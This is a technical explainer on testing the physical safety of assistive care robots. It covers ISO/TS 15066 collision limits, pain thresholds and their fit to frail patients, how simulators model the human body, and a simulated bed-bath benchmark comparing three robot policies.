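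Suppose a robot of effective mass m_R hits a resting body part of mass m_H at speed v. The robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. At that moment the tissue is squeezed hardest, so the force is at its peak. Momentum is conserved, which makes the shared speed m_R × v / (m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy that has gone into the tissue by then is

½ μ v², with μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

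μ is the reduced mass of the pair. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F² / 2k. Setting the two energies equal gives

v = F / √(μk)

For example, a KUKA iiwa arm might swing into the chest of someone in bed. The arm's moving parts weigh about 20 kg, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). ISO/TS 15066 lets engineers calculate the arm's effective mass as half its moving mass plus whatever it carries, which gives 10 kg for an empty arm. The ISO values for the chest are a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and a force limit of 140 N. The limit doubles to 280 N for contacts shorter than half a second.

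If the chest is free to move, μ = 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kg and √(8 × 25,000) is about 447. The permitted speed is 280 / 447, or 0.63 m/s.

If a firm bed holds the chest in place, the person can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body part as infinitely heavy in this case, which makes μ equal to the robot's own 10 kg. The stricter limit of 140 N applies because the contact may last, so the permitted speed falls to 140 / √(10 × 25,000) = 0.28 m/s. On a soft mattress, the permitted speed would be between this and the speed for a person who can recoil freely.

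Clamping matters even more for light body parts. A free hand has an effective mass of only 0.6 kg, so the formula allows the same arm to hit it at up to about 1.4 m/s. If the hand is against a bed rail, the limit is 0.16 m/s.

The specification doesn't say exactly how to apply the formula to a short impact on a body part that can't move away. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper named after the specification, shows four ways to interpret it for this case, so two testers could follow the same document and arrive at different speeds.

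### Slow contact

The formula covers only the energy the robot brings into the collision and leaves out motors that keep pushing afterwards, which are the more likely danger during a wash. With the ISO stiffness, 140 N compresses the chest by 5.6 mm. An arm creeping forward at 0.05 m/s, far below the speed limit, covers that distance in about 0.11 seconds. A policy that acts ten times a second gets roughly one chance to react. Care robots therefore need a limit on force during contact as well as on speed before it.

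A simulator calculates the contact force directly, so testers don't need the formula to score a simulated trial. But the formula shows how errors in the simulation affect the result. Rearranged, it is F = v√(μk), so if the simulated tissue is four times too soft, the calculated impact force is half the true value, and a harmful blow may pass the test.

For the same reason, testers can't simply put the newer limits into the old formula. Doing so with the measured 80 N for the breastbone would give a permitted speed of 0.16 m/s in the clamped case, but DGUV warns that combining new limits with old stiffness values gives incorrect results and could endanger people. Fraunhofer and DGUV's own research institute have since derived new stiffness values from the same volunteers.

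Estimating the robot's mass can also introduce error. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the usual rule, which counts half the mass of the robot's moving parts, was often too cautious but underestimated the danger in some arm positions. A robot arm is harder to push back in some directions than in others. A simulator has the position of every joint and the mass of every link, so it can calculate the effective mass in the direction of the blow.

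### Whether the limits fit patients

A force limit set at the onset of pain protects factory workers because pain starts well before injury, and a worker who feels it can pull away or shout. Many care recipients lack one or both of these protections.

Thin, fragile skin may tear under a force that causes little pain, and brittle bones may break with little warning. Someone with nerve damage may feel nothing, while someone with advanced dementia may feel pain but be unable to report it. The volunteers were of working age, about 40 on average, and doctors had excluded anyone whose health problems might cause complications or bias the results. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about the patients most at risk.

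They also measured the wrong kind of load for some injuries. A skin tear happens when friction, shear or a knock separates the layers of the skin. Wiping constantly produces shear, which is force along the surface. If the friction coefficient between cloth and skin is 0.5, a cloth pressed down with 20 N drags on the skin with 10 N. The Fraunhofer pinching device measured only the force straight into the body. Its designers had good reason to think that this force causes most of the pain, but it may not predict tears well.

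Pressure injuries develop when pressure, often together with shear, deprives tissue of blood for too long, usually over a bone such as the heel or tailbone. The pressure can be far too low to hurt at first. Healthy people shift their weight without thinking about it, but a paralysed or sedated person may not. ISO's limits distinguish only between contacts shorter and longer than half a second, so the same limit applies whether a robot's forearm presses on someone for five seconds or an hour. This hardly matters when a robot washes someone, but pressure injury could be the main hazard when a robot holds someone in position.

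A robot can stay within a force limit and still overload a joint, and this is more likely if the joint has permanently stiffened (a contracture). At the 100 N limit, a push on the forearm 25 cm from the elbow puts 25 newton-metres on the joint, like hanging a 10 kg weight from the arm at that point.

Repeated contact adds uncertainty. The volunteers had only a few tests at each spot, with at least 45 seconds between pinches, but a patient may have the same patch of skin wiped twice a day for months.

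### Personal preferences

People also differ in where they will accept a robot's touch. In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 98 people aged 32 to 77, many with disabilities or limited mobility, and asked them to rate robot contact on 37 regions of the body. For practical help, participants preferred contact on the arms, hands and back, and rarely chose the buttocks or genitals.

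The team turned these answers into a comfort limit for each region:

comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × sensitivity ratio

The pain limits are the Fraunhofer values. The sensitivity ratio is the number of times participants chose a region, divided by the number for the most popular region. If they chose the abdomen half as often as the most popular region, the abdomen's limit would be 0.7 × 60 × 0.5 = 21 N.

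This is a reasonable starting point, but the ratio measures willingness to be touched at all, not tolerance for force. Someone may dislike a robot near their stomach and still prefer a firm wipe to a light one that tickles. The formula also sets the limit close to zero for regions that people rarely chose, so a robot that followed it strictly would fail to clean some of the areas that most need washing.

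Madan and colleagues let the person correct the robot. If someone says "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot lowers its force limit for the abdomen slightly and moves away. Before continuing, it practises in a simulated copy of the scene, because its arm may be touching the person in several places along its length, and easing the pressure on the stomach can increase it on the shoulder. In a bathing trial with eight people, none of whom had a visible mobility limitation, seven preferred this method to one that dealt with the largest excess force first.

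In a separate test, 10 of 11 young adults preferred describing their discomfort in words to requesting a change in newtons. Words are easier for the user, but this approach depends on a person who can feel the contact and talk about it. Some patients won't complain, so testers should repeat the trials with a simulated person who never complains.

### Choosing a limit

A tester can start by recording more than peak force. Each quantity below indicates a different injury, and the pain experiments provide limits for only the first two quantities.

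| Quantity | What it can catch | Limit from pain experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force on each region | Hard blows and clamping | Yes, for healthy adults |
| Peak pressure | Edges, and force on a bone | Yes, but the studies disagree |
| Force along the skin | Skin tears | No |
| Pressure and its duration | Pressure injury | No |
| Torque on each joint | Strain on a stiff joint | No |

On the trunk and face, the measured Fraunhofer limits are a better starting point than the ISO table because they are lower. Testers then usually scale the limits down. He et al., for example, multiply them by 0.35. A more transparent way to do part of this scaling is to decide what share of healthy people may feel pain and read the force off the fitted curve. For the forearm, a 5% share gives 35 N and a 1% share gives 23 N. The 1% figure is less certain because the curve is based on 40 volunteers, too few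 to observe a one-in-a-hundred threshold directly.

This step only corrects for the generous percentile. The limit needs a further reduction for frail patients, and I know of no experiment that shows how large it should be. A clinician who knows the patient can rule out contact near a wound, lower the limit over fragile skin and set a safe range for each joint. Recordings of skilled carers would also help. If nurses wash frail patients with a certain force and rarely hurt them, that force is a reference point that doesn't depend on healthy volunteers.

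The force limit must be high enough for the task, because a wipe needs some force to clean and a lift needs enough to hold the person. If the limit is too low, the robot will either fail to help or exceed it on every trial.

As with severity scores, testers should check whether a different limit would change their conclusion. Suppose policy A presses with 30 N in every wash, while policy B presses with 15 N in 99 of 100 washes and 60 N in the other. With a 35 N limit, A never fails and B fails in 1% of washes, so A looks safer. With a 25 N limit, A fails every time and B still fails in 1%. If testers publish the peak force from every trial, clinicians can apply the limit that suits a particular patient.

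Using a single scaling factor for the whole body is also arbitrary, because frailty doesn't always weaken every part equally. A person may have strong legs but very thin skin on the forearms. The choice of 5% or 1% is a value judgement about how much pain is acceptable in order to wash someone.

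## How a simulator represents the person being cared for

A force limit is useful only if the simulator calculates the force correctly, which depends as much on the simulated body as on the robot. A simulated forearm that is too heavy, too stiff or fixed in place can make a robot pass or fail for reasons that would not apply to a real patient.

Researchers build a simulated person in layers, but few simulators include every layer because each takes time to build and compute. A simulator that lacks a layer can't reveal the failures that depend on that layer, even if the robot would often cause them in a real bedroom.

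| Layer | What it describes | A failure that cannot appear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and mass | The size and weight of each body part | The robot misses a short person's mouth or drops a heavy arm |
| Jointed skeleton | Which parts can move, and in which directions | A push on the wrist twists the shoulder |
| Joint limits | How far each joint can go | The robot bends a stiff elbow too far |
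| Soft tissue | How skin, fat and muscle give way | An edge concentrates pressure over a bone |
| Clothing and bedding | Sleeves, blankets and the mattress | A cuff snags, or a blanket hides the hand from the camera |
| Behaviour | What the person does during the trial | The robot relies on help that the person can't give |

### One step of the simulation

The physics engine advances a simulation in very short steps. Masselink, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the human-exoskeleton interaction interface*, used steps of 2 milliseconds. At that rate, 50 steps pass between two decisions of a policy that acts ten times a second. In one such step, with invented numbers, a robot presses a washcloth onto a raised forearm:

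1. **Command.** The policy has asked for a small change in the robot's joint angles. The engine converts the remaining gap between the actual and requested angles into motor torques, up to the motors' maximum.
2. **Contact detection.** The engine looks for surfaces that touch or overlap. It finds that the cloth has sunk 2 mm into the forearm, 20 cm from the elbow.
3. **Contact force.** In the simplest model, the surface pushes back like a spring and damper. With a stiffness of 5 N/mm and no further sinking, the force is 10 newtons. Other engines solve for the forces that stop the surfaces from passing through each other.
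4. **Body response.** The same 10 newtons act on the robot and the person in opposite directions. At the elbow they produce a torque of 10 × 0.2 = 2 newton-metres. If the forearm and hand have a moment of inertia of 0.08 kg·m², the elbow accelerates at 25 rad/s² and gains about 3 degrees per second during this step.
5. **Limits and update.** If a joint has reached its limit, the engine adds a torque that resists further bending. Then it moves everything to its new position.

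Some simulators play back a recorded human movement instead of modelling how the body responds to contact. He and colleagues criticise this approach because contact cannot deform the body or move its joints. A robot could lean on the forearm with 200 newtons, and the elbow would still follow the recording. Trials with such a body, or with a rigid body that has no joints, can never show the robot pushing a joint past its limit.

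### Joints and muscles

The simulated person in *Assistive Gym* has 40 movable joints. In a real arm, the range of one joint depends on the position of the others, so a fixed minimum and maximum angle for each joint can't accurately describe how the arm moves. Erickson and colleagues therefore added a neural network, trained on recordings of human movement, that classifies each arm pose as possible or impossible. If the arm enters an impossible pose, the simulator returns it to the last possible one.

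This keeps the arm realistic, but it also prevents the recorded angles from showing a serious injury. To find overbent joints, a tester has to record how often the simulator corrected the pose and how hard the robot was pushing at the time.

A single range per joint also doesn't distinguish how far a person can move the joint alone (the active range) from how far a caregiver can move it (the passive range). *RCareWorld* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a simulator designed with occupational therapists, caregivers and care recipients, uses both ranges.

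Suppose a woman can lift her own arm to 40 degrees (her active range), and a carer can raise it to 100 (her passive range). If the simulator contains only the passive range, the simulated woman may lift her arm to 100 degrees unaided to meet a sleeve, and testers will never see the robot wait for a posture the real woman can't reach. If it contains only the active range, a safe assisted lift to 80 degrees will look like an injury.

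*RCareWorld* can also move the body with simulated muscles. The active force of each muscle is

force = a × F_max × f_L × f_V

where a is the muscle's activation, F_max is its greatest force, and f_L and f_V adjust for its length and the speed at which it shortens. Ye's team set F_max from manual muscle tests, in which a therapist grades a patient's strength. They acknowledge that these grades are subjective, and the conversion assumes that each step between grades represents the same gain in strength. An error here matters when a robot traps an arm, because strength determines whether the person can pull free.

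### Soft tissue

A simulator that doesn't model soft tissue can still compute a reasonable total force, but not a realistic contact area. Pressure depends on both, so its estimates of pressure, and of much of the risk to skin, are largely guesswork.

Simulating soft tissue takes a lot of computation. When Ye and colleagues simulated one person nodding in an empty scene, the plain skeleton ran at 507 frames per second, the version with muscles at 447, and a skeleton with soft tissue at 87, which is still fast enough for real time.

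A fast model may not be accurate. Masselink's team tested two soft-tissue models in MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics, against a finite-element model, which engineers often use to calculate how materials deform. They pressed a plate 10 mm into a simplified thigh. The force rose in a similar pattern in both programs, but MuJoCo's tissue was too stiff, with typical force errors of 39 and 54 newtons for the two models. Both errors exceed the 35-newton limit that He and colleagues set for the forearm.

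Tissue that is too stiff exaggerates the force at a given depth, so this error would make a test too strict. But MuJoCo's tissue also lost less than a quarter as much energy as the reference tissue when pressed and released, so it springs back too readily. The reference was itself a model of silicone, not a measurement of a person. He and colleagues tuned their soft body more directly, to match pushes on a manikin.

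The thigh test covered about 20 seconds of simulated time, which took 89 minutes to run in MuJoCo and five and a half minutes in the finite-element program. At MuJoCo's speed, the 50,000 rollouts used to train each *Assistive Gym* policy would take more than eight years on one computer. Researchers could instead train with a simple body, then repeat a few hundred of the most worrying contacts with a detailed body.

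### Clothing, bedding and behaviour

Cloth is slow to simulate, so researchers often simulate only the garment that the robot handles. This is enough to show some snags, but it leaves out blankets that can hide the person's arm from the robot. A rigid simulated mattress can also exaggerate the force on a trapped limb, and it holds the body higher than a soft mattress would.

A person's behaviour is harder to represent than any material. Someone holding still and someone who is passive, such as a sedated patient, look the same until the robot touches them. The person holding still resists the push, which raises the force, while the sedated patient's arm may slide off the bed. Testers need to simulate both kinds of behaviour, because a robot that is gentle with a loose arm may press too hard on a braced one.

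Erickson and colleagues also trained a simulated person to cooperate with the robot. The person and the robot had separate control policies but learned from the same reward, so the person learned to turn an arm over when this helped the robot reach it. Success in bathing rose from 24% with a still person to 81% with a cooperative one, and in dressing from 26% to 89%. Across five tasks, the average gain was about 30 percentage points. A different robot scored best in each of the two bathing tests, but all four robots earned more reward with the cooperative person.

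A simulated partner trained on the robot's reward is close to an ideal helper, who never misunderstands the robot or wants to stop. If testers used only this partner, they would conclude that the washing robot succeeds four times in five, but a patient who can't turn their arm over might get a much worse wash. The test also wouldn't show whether the robot lets go when someone pulls away.

For tremor, *Assistive Gym* adds an offset to the angle that the person is trying to hold:

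angle at step t = intended angle + ε × (−1)ᵗ

The simulator draws the offset ε between 0 and 20 degrees when it creates the person, then flips its sign at every step. At ten steps a second, the target swings back and forth five times a second. This tests whether the robot can follow a shaking head with a spoon, but it gives the robot no practice with spasms, which come without warning and may be far stronger. If the simulated body has muscles, a tester could imitate a spasm by suddenly raising the activation a.

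### From scenes built by hand to scenes built on request

*Assistive Gym* and *RCareWorld* are the starting points for much of this work, and both require researchers to set up each task by hand. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPHRI*, automated that job. A user types a request such as "scratch a person's right forearm", and an AI model that handles text and images expands it into a fixed description of the task. The system then builds the scene in four stages:

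1. It chooses the person's body shape and posture.
2. It places the person on a bed, chair or other furniture.
3. It places the robot within reach.
4. It writes code for the robot's movement, using the positions of the person's joints and the surface of the body.

At each stage, one AI agent makes a proposal, and a second, the critic, examines images and measurements and suggests corrections. A third, the orchestrator, can order another attempt or a return to an earlier stage. For example, if the robot can't reach the person's ankle, rewriting the movement won't help, but moving the robot closer might.

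Wang's team generated 50 scenes, including sponge baths, skin checks and massage for swollen limbs, without manual intervention. The critics rejected at least one proposal in every scene, and each scene took 16 rounds of criticism on average. Generating all 50 took 254 hours of graphics-processor time, about five hours per scene.

To see which parts of the system mattered, the team used different versions of it to create a scene for a back-and-leg bath, then tested each scene on 100 simulated bodies. With the full system, the robot could reach every planned point on all of the bodies. Without the orchestrator, this fell to 57%, and with the critics removed as well, it fell to zero. Each version produced only one scene for this test, so part of the difference may be luck.

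| | *Assistive Gym* | *RCareWorld* | *GenPHRI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | An average man and an average woman | Six care recipients with disabilities | Randomly varied body shapes |
| Soft tissue | No | Optional | No |
| Scenes | Six tasks, built by hand | Six tasks, built by hand | 50 scenes from written requests |
| Real people in the paper's robot trials | None | One person washed | 12 people washed and scratched |

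*GenPHRI* therefore offers the most varied scenes but a simpler body than *RCareWorld*. Wang and colleagues left out soft tissue because it exceeded their computing budget, and their policies receive no force readings. In simulated tests, a target on the skin counts as completed when the tool passes within 2 cm of it. A policy could score well while pressing far too hard, or without touching the person at all.

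The tests with real people give better evidence. Wang's team trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on a real robot with 12 volunteers. The washing policy removed 80% of small targets from the volunteers' backs and legs, compared with 86% in simulation. The scratching policy reached 79% of its targets on the forearm, compared with 92% in simulation.

When the volunteers moved their arm once during the scratching, completion fell to 63%. In the simulated test, completion was 92% both with and without movement, but the arm shifted by only 2 to 3 cm, while the volunteers chose how far to move. The robot's training had also not included people who moved.

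Ye's team had tried a similar transfer with one person, chosen because their body dimensions matched those of one of the simulated care recipients. The robot successfully wiped the person's arm in four of five trials. Matching the simulated patient's size does not reproduce the spinal cord injury of the real patient the model was based on, so the trials are weak evidence of how the robot would treat that patient.

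### Fitting the numbers to a real body

Developers often set the stiffness of a simulated contact by trial and error until it looks right. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristics*, fitted it to measurements instead. Their robot follows people as they walk and holds them by a strap around the pelvis, ready to catch them if they lose balance. They modelled the connection as a spring and damper along six axes, three for sliding and three for turning. Along each axis,

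force or torque = k × displacement + d × speed

The six stiffnesses k and six damping values d make 12 numbers to fit.

Five healthy volunteers leaned, turned and reached while wearing the strap at 8 to 10 tightness settings. Cameras tracked markers on the pelvis and on the strap's two attachment points. Each volunteer then chose the setting that felt safe and comfortable. Tightening the strap beyond roughly that point hardly reduced how far the pelvis could turn, so the team used it as the standard setting.

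For the fit, the simulator moved a virtual pelvis along the recorded path and calculated how the attachment points would move with a trial set of 12 numbers. A search program adjusted the numbers to reduce the error

J = (position error / 41 mm)² + (speed error / 80 mm/s)²

with both squared errors averaged over the recording. The best fits had an average J of 1.28. If both parts contributed equally, this would correspond to typical errors of about 33 mm and 64 mm/s, which is not especially close. On a second recording from the same person, J rose to 1.46, so the fit had captured more than the quirks of one recording.

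The team then simulated a sixth volunteer using the average values from the other five, without individual fitting. During walking, the spread of the simulated strap's movement was smaller than the real strap's by 14% from side to side, 20% forwards and backwards, and 47% vertically. Horizontally, it still matched the real strap much better than a deliberately loose or rigid strap did.

The effect on the sixth volunteer's walking gives mixed evidence. The real robot reduced the hip's range of motion by 6.4 degrees and the knee's by 5.4, compared with 5.5 and 5.4 degrees in simulation. But the deliberately loose strap gave almost the same reduction at the hip, 5.3 degrees, so only the knee result clearly supports the fitted values. At the ankle, the real range increased by 2.7 degrees, while the simulated range decreased by 0.8.

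Yang and colleagues conclude that seven of the 12 numbers can have the same value for different people, because the fits varied little from person to person compared with repeated fits for the same person. This could mean that people are alike or that the recordings don't determine these numbers. Vertical stiffness is one of the seven, even though its 95% interval runs from 377 to 39,400 N/m.

The team compared movements but not forces, which is the largest gap for a safety test. The 95% interval for the sideways stiffness runs from 808 to 5,540 N/m, so a 10 mm shift could mean a push of anywhere from 8 to 55 newtons. A tester could use the same procedure for a washing robot and add the readings from its wrist sensor to the fit, which would narrow the range considerably.

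### Whose bodies the simulator contains

Randomisation means varying the person during training and testing, so that a policy doesn't depend on one body. Before a simulated run, *Assistive Gym* picks the man or the woman and gives them one limitation: tremor, weakness or a reduced range of motion. Weakness leaves a joint with 25% to 100% of its usual strength, and a reduced range leaves it with 50% to 100% of its usual movement. *GenPHRI* draws the numbers that describe body shape from a normal distribution and also varies the positions of the camera and robot.

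Random variation only covers what the designers chose to vary. Both bodies in *Assistive Gym* have average height and weight, even though a taller or shorter torso would put the mouth where the robot doesn't expect it. *GenPHRI* varies body shape much more, but it draws shapes from a bell curve, so extremes are rare. Among 100 bodies, about two will be more than two standard deviations above average on any one aspect of shape, and probably none will be more than three. Even a varied population may therefore lack a very heavy patient, whose arm is especially hard to lift.

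A simulator can also leave out combinations of impairments. Many people with Parkinson's disease have both tremor and stiff joints, but *Assistive Gym* never gives a simulated person both. Severe cases are also rare. In 3,000 rollouts, about 1,000 people would have a reduced range of movement, but only about 200 of those would have less than 60% of the usual range. Even if the robot harmed none of those 200, we could only conclude from the 3/n rule that its failure rate for them is below 1.5%.

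*RCareWorld* represents disability most directly. Its six care recipients are based on clinical data, including measured joint ranges and strength, on people with a brainstem stroke, spinal cord injuries at three levels, cerebral palsy, and paralysis of the left side. But six people cannot cover the variation within even one of these conditions, and none represents someone with dementia or the brittle bones of old age. Ye's team also used general body data to estimate how each person's weight is divided between body parts. A leg that has lost muscle after years of paralysis would probably weigh less than estimated.

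The checks on these models also left out older people. Wang's volunteers were 18 to 35 years old and Yang's were 21 to 40, so the results support the models for younger adults, who are not the main users of care robots.

### How a missing group hides a failure

*Assistive Gym* reduces a joint's range by multiplying its lower limit, which is negative, and its upper limit, which is positive, by the same factor, so the narrower range always includes zero. If zero is a straight elbow and the usual range is −10 to 150 degrees, halving it gives −5 to 75 degrees. The simulated person has trouble bending the arm but can always straighten it, so this method can't represent a contracture that keeps the elbow bent.

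If a contracture limits a person's elbow to between 60 and 100 degrees, no scaling factor will produce that range, however many bodies the simulator draws. A dressing robot that straightens every arm before sliding on the sleeve could complete 3,000 rollouts without straining an elbow. The 3/n rule would put its rate of elbow injuries below 1 in 1,000, even though it might injure this person.

Suppose the robot then goes to a care home where one resident in ten has such an elbow, and it strains the joint half the times it dresses them. Across all residents, it would strain an elbow in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of dressings. That is 50 times the upper bound, which held only for a population without contractures.

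Automatic scene generation can leave out the same people less obviously. *GenPHRI* uses a critic to check bodies for implausible bending and broken-looking limbs. This catches the generator's mistakes, but the critic could also flag a severely contracted wrist as one. *GenPHRI* also supports only people who are sitting or lying down, so it can't show a robot knocking over a standing person.

*RCareWorld* takes each joint's range from clinical measurements, so it could represent a contracted elbow. Testers should therefore start by listing the people a robot will serve and asking clinicians for their joint ranges, strength and typical movements. They should then run separate rollouts for each group and report failures by group. If 300 rollouts with contracted elbows produced no failures, that would be good evidence that the failure rate for that simulated group is below 1%.

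## Scoring contact as well as task success in a simulated bed bath

If a simulated body deforms under a washcloth, testers can score how the robot touched the person as well as whether it finished the job. A benchmark by He and colleagues does this with a fixed set of tests that other researchers can run on their own control policies. The team tested three policies on parts of a simulated bed bath. One usually finished the task but often pressed too hard, another touched gently but rarely washed anything, and the third never touched the right part of the body.

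### A soft shell around a skeleton

The simulated person lies on their back on a nursing bed. They have a jointed skeleton, with a soft shell around the bones of the forearm, upper arm and abdomen. No controller moves the person, so their limbs move only because of gravity or contact.

Small springs and dampers, called anchors, tie each shell to the bone beneath it. Three equations describe how a push travels from the skin to the joints. The first gives the force f in the anchors:

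f = K φ + D φ̇

Here φ is how far the shell has shifted from its normal place on the bone, and φ̇ is the speed of that shift. K is the stiffness of the anchors and D is their damping. The second equation describes the shell:

M_s ẍ + f_int = f_ext − Sᵀ f

The positions of points on the shell are x, and M_s is their mass. The shell's own resistance to deformation is f_int, the robot's push is f_ext, and Sᵀ assigns the anchor forces to the right points. The minus sign is there because the anchors pull the shell back. The third equation moves the skeleton:

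M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + g(q) = τ + Σᵣ Jᵣᵀ fᵣ

The joint angles are q. The left side covers inertia, forces due to motion, and gravity. On the right, τ is any torque that drives the joints directly, and the sum adds the anchor forces from every soft region r. Each Jᵣᵀ converts a force on the body into joint torques.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot pushes on the forearm with 20 newtons, 20 cm from the elbow, and that the anchors there have a combined stiffness of 4 newtons per millimetre. The shell sinks 5 mm, at which point the anchors transmit all 20 newtons to the bone. This produces a torque of 4 newton-metres at the elbow, which turns unless it has already reached the end of its range.

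The camera images are rendered from a separate visual skin that follows only the joint angles, so they show when an arm moves but not when the washcloth sinks into it. A policy therefore can't use these images to estimate pressure from the dent in the skin.

### Pushes on a manikin

To choose realistic values for the soft body, the team pushed a robot arm into the forearm and abdomen of a medical manikin with a soft surface and movable joints. The arm used impedance control, which makes it yield to contact like a spring and damper. They recorded how the force rose as the arm pressed deeper, repeated the pushes in simulation, and fitted the simulated body to the measured curves.

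This calibration covers only pressing into the surface. The team did not measure, and makes no claims about, how much energy the surface absorbs or how it recovers when the arm withdraws. A straight push also gives little information about how a cloth drags along skin. Scrubbing involves all of these, so its forces are less certain than those of pushing.

The simulated upper arm reuses the forearm's calibration values. He and colleagues advise using the upper arm's force scores only to compare policies.

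### Seven short tasks

The benchmark splits the bath into seven short tasks, each with an instruction in ordinary language such as "gently scrub the abdomen".

| Region | Touch | Push | Scrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Upper arm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Abdomen | Yes | No | Yes |

A touch has to make contact in the right place, a push has to move or indent the body, and a scrub has to keep contact while sliding. The team left out pushing the upper arm because a push so close to the shoulder hardly moves the arm.

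They also left out lifting and repositioning the arm, which can be the more forceful part of a bath. In Lakshmipathy and Pollard's recordings, the clinicians wore pressure-sensing gloves. When they used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand steadying the body rather than the wiping hand.

Each policy attempts every task from 20 starting positions, which makes 140 runs. The person's arm starts at an angle between 45 and 60 degrees. The body, bed and robot stay the same.

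### What the policy must not know

A policy that could read the simulator's exact contact forces and joint angles could score well in simulation by pressing until the force reached 34 newtons, but it would fail with a patient if it couldn't locate a forearm in a camera image.

He and colleagues therefore give the policy only what a robot could get from a camera and its own joints. The policy receives colour and depth images, a cloud of 3D points, outlines of the person and the robot, body landmarks estimated from the images, and the position of the robot's tool. A separate scoring program reads the quantities hidden from the policy directly from the simulator.

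This rule is stricter about contact force than it needs to be for realism, because many real robots can measure the total force at the wrist. In *Towards an Assistive Robot that Autonomously Performs Bed Baths for Patient Hygiene* (King, Chen and colleagues, 2010), a robot with a wrist force sensor washed one person's arm and leg. It lowered its hand until the downward force reached 2 newtons, then adjusted its target position 20 times a second to keep that force between 1 and 3 newtons. It stopped if the total force exceeded 30 newtons.

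The force results below therefore describe robots that work by vision alone. A policy that presses too hard in this benchmark might do much better with a wrist sensor.

### Five measures and a force gate

The scoring program calculates five measures for each run:

| Measure | Definition | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | Largest contact force during the run | Lower |
| Joint-limit margin | Distance between the person's joint angle and the nearer end of its range | Higher |
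| Task success | Whether the robot completed the touch, push or scrub | Yes |
| Motion activity | Time spent moving divided by total time | Higher |
| Force stability | Standard deviation of the force during contact | Lower |

The force from a washcloth that presses steadily with 10 newtons has a standard deviation of zero. If the force alternates between 5 and 15 newtons for equal times, the average is still 10 newtons but the standard deviation is 5. The team included motion activity because a robot that keeps stopping and starting may make the person anxious, although they did not test this.

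Before comparing policies, the team ran scripted movements to check that the measures responded as they should. For example, deeper pushes raised the peak force, and pauses lowered the motion activity.

If the robot never makes valid contact, the run counts as a failure and has no force score. A policy's typical force therefore reflects only the runs with valid contact. A robot that almost never touches anyone could look gentle on this measure, so testers should publish the number of contacts alongside the typical force.

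Safety-gated success combines three conditions. The robot must complete the task, touch the correct region, and keep its peak force within

force gate = 0.35 × pain-onset value for that region

The pain-onset values are the Fraunhofer limits for slow pinching, which Behrens, Pliske and colleagues published in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022). They are 100 N for the forearm and upper arm, which gives a gate of 35 N for each, and 60 N for the abdomen, which gives a gate of 21 N.

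Using the same factor for every region does not protect each one equally. Behrens and colleagues fitted pain curves to a group of healthy adults that was 70% male. Those curves imply that about 5% of such a group would feel pain at 35 N on the forearm, 11% at 35 N on the upper arm and 17% at 21 N on the abdomen. For a group of women, the abdominal figure rises to about 38%. To limit pain to 5% of the mixed group in every region, the gates would need to be roughly 35 N for the forearm, 27 N for the upper arm and 13 N for the abdomen.

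### Three policies

The first policy is a state machine, a program that works through a fixed series of steps. It takes one picture at the start, estimates where the body part is and prepares a few scripted movements. A language model then picks the movement that fits the instruction. The robot carries it out without taking another picture, so it doesn't adjust if the body part moves.

The second, VoxPoser, uses AI models for language and images to assign values to the space around the robot. The robot then plans a path towards favourable places and away from unfavourable ones. VoxPoser had no training on the bathing tasks.

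The third, π0.5 (pi-0.5), is a general-purpose model that turns images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. He and colleagues used a public version trained on a large set of Franka arm demonstrations and did not retrain it for care.

| Result in 140 runs | State machine | VoxPoser | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 102 (72.9%) | 39 (27.9%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Success on the correct region | 102 (72.9%) | 39 (27.9%) | 0 |
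| Safety-gated success | 79 (56.4%) | 39 (27.9%) | 0 |
| Median peak force | 19.48 N | 1.46 N | 15.39 N |
| Median force variation | 3.52 N | 0.21 N | 4.42 N |
| Median share of time moving | 79% | 88% | 99.9% |

All the forces for π0.5 come from contact with the wrong part of the body. π0.5 also has the best score for continuous movement, so that score means little on its own.

The joint-limit margin was nearly the same for all three policies. In each policy's median push, a joint was 0.02 to 0.08 degrees past its limit. VoxPoser rarely completed a push, yet its margin was almost the same as the state machine's, so pushing probably wasn't the main reason the joint was past its limit. One of the person's joints may already have been resting at its limit. The force gate doesn't include this measure. If it had required a positive margin, at least half of the scored pushes would have failed.

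### Finishing too hard

The state machine pressed too hard in 23 of its 102 successful runs, or 23% (95% interval about 16% to 32%), and lost those successes at the force gate. It lost none at the region check. It also exceeded the force gate in 13 runs that had already failed the task.

A likely reason is that the robot can't correct its first estimate. If it estimates the surface of the forearm to be 1 cm too deep and the robot's arm follows its path stiffly, it will try to push 1 cm into the body. At a contact stiffness of 4 N/mm, that would produce 40 newtons of force. The robot would still touch the right place and complete the movement, so an ordinary success rate would count the run as a success.

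The result depends on the factor of 0.35, which He and colleagues call a conservative example, not a precisely calibrated value. They recalculated the results for factors from 0.20 to 1.00. Madan and colleagues started from a factor of 0.7 with the same pain values.

| Factor | Gate on the arm | Gate on the abdomen | State machine | VoxPoser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 N | 12 N | 49 (35.0%) | 39 (27.9%) |
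| 0.35 | 35 N | 21 N | 79 (56.4%) | 39 (27.9%) |
| 0.70 | 70 N | 42 N | 100 (71.4%) | 39 (27.9%) |
| 1.00 | 100 N | 60 N | 101 (72.1%) | 39 (27.9%) |

π0.5 stays at zero throughout. At a factor of 1.00, one of the state machine's successes still exceeds the pain-onset value itself. With the gates of 35, 27 and 13 N from the 5% calculation, its total would be somewhere between 49 and 79, because those gates lie between the rows for 0.20 and 0.35.

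The team conclude that the policies rank in the same order across the whole range. This is true of the counts, but at 0.20 the state machine leads VoxPoser by only 10 runs in 140, which could easily be due to chance. A patient with very fragile skin might need an even lower gate. All of VoxPoser's successes stayed within 20 N on the arm and 12 N on the abdomen, so it could overtake the state machine at that lower gate.

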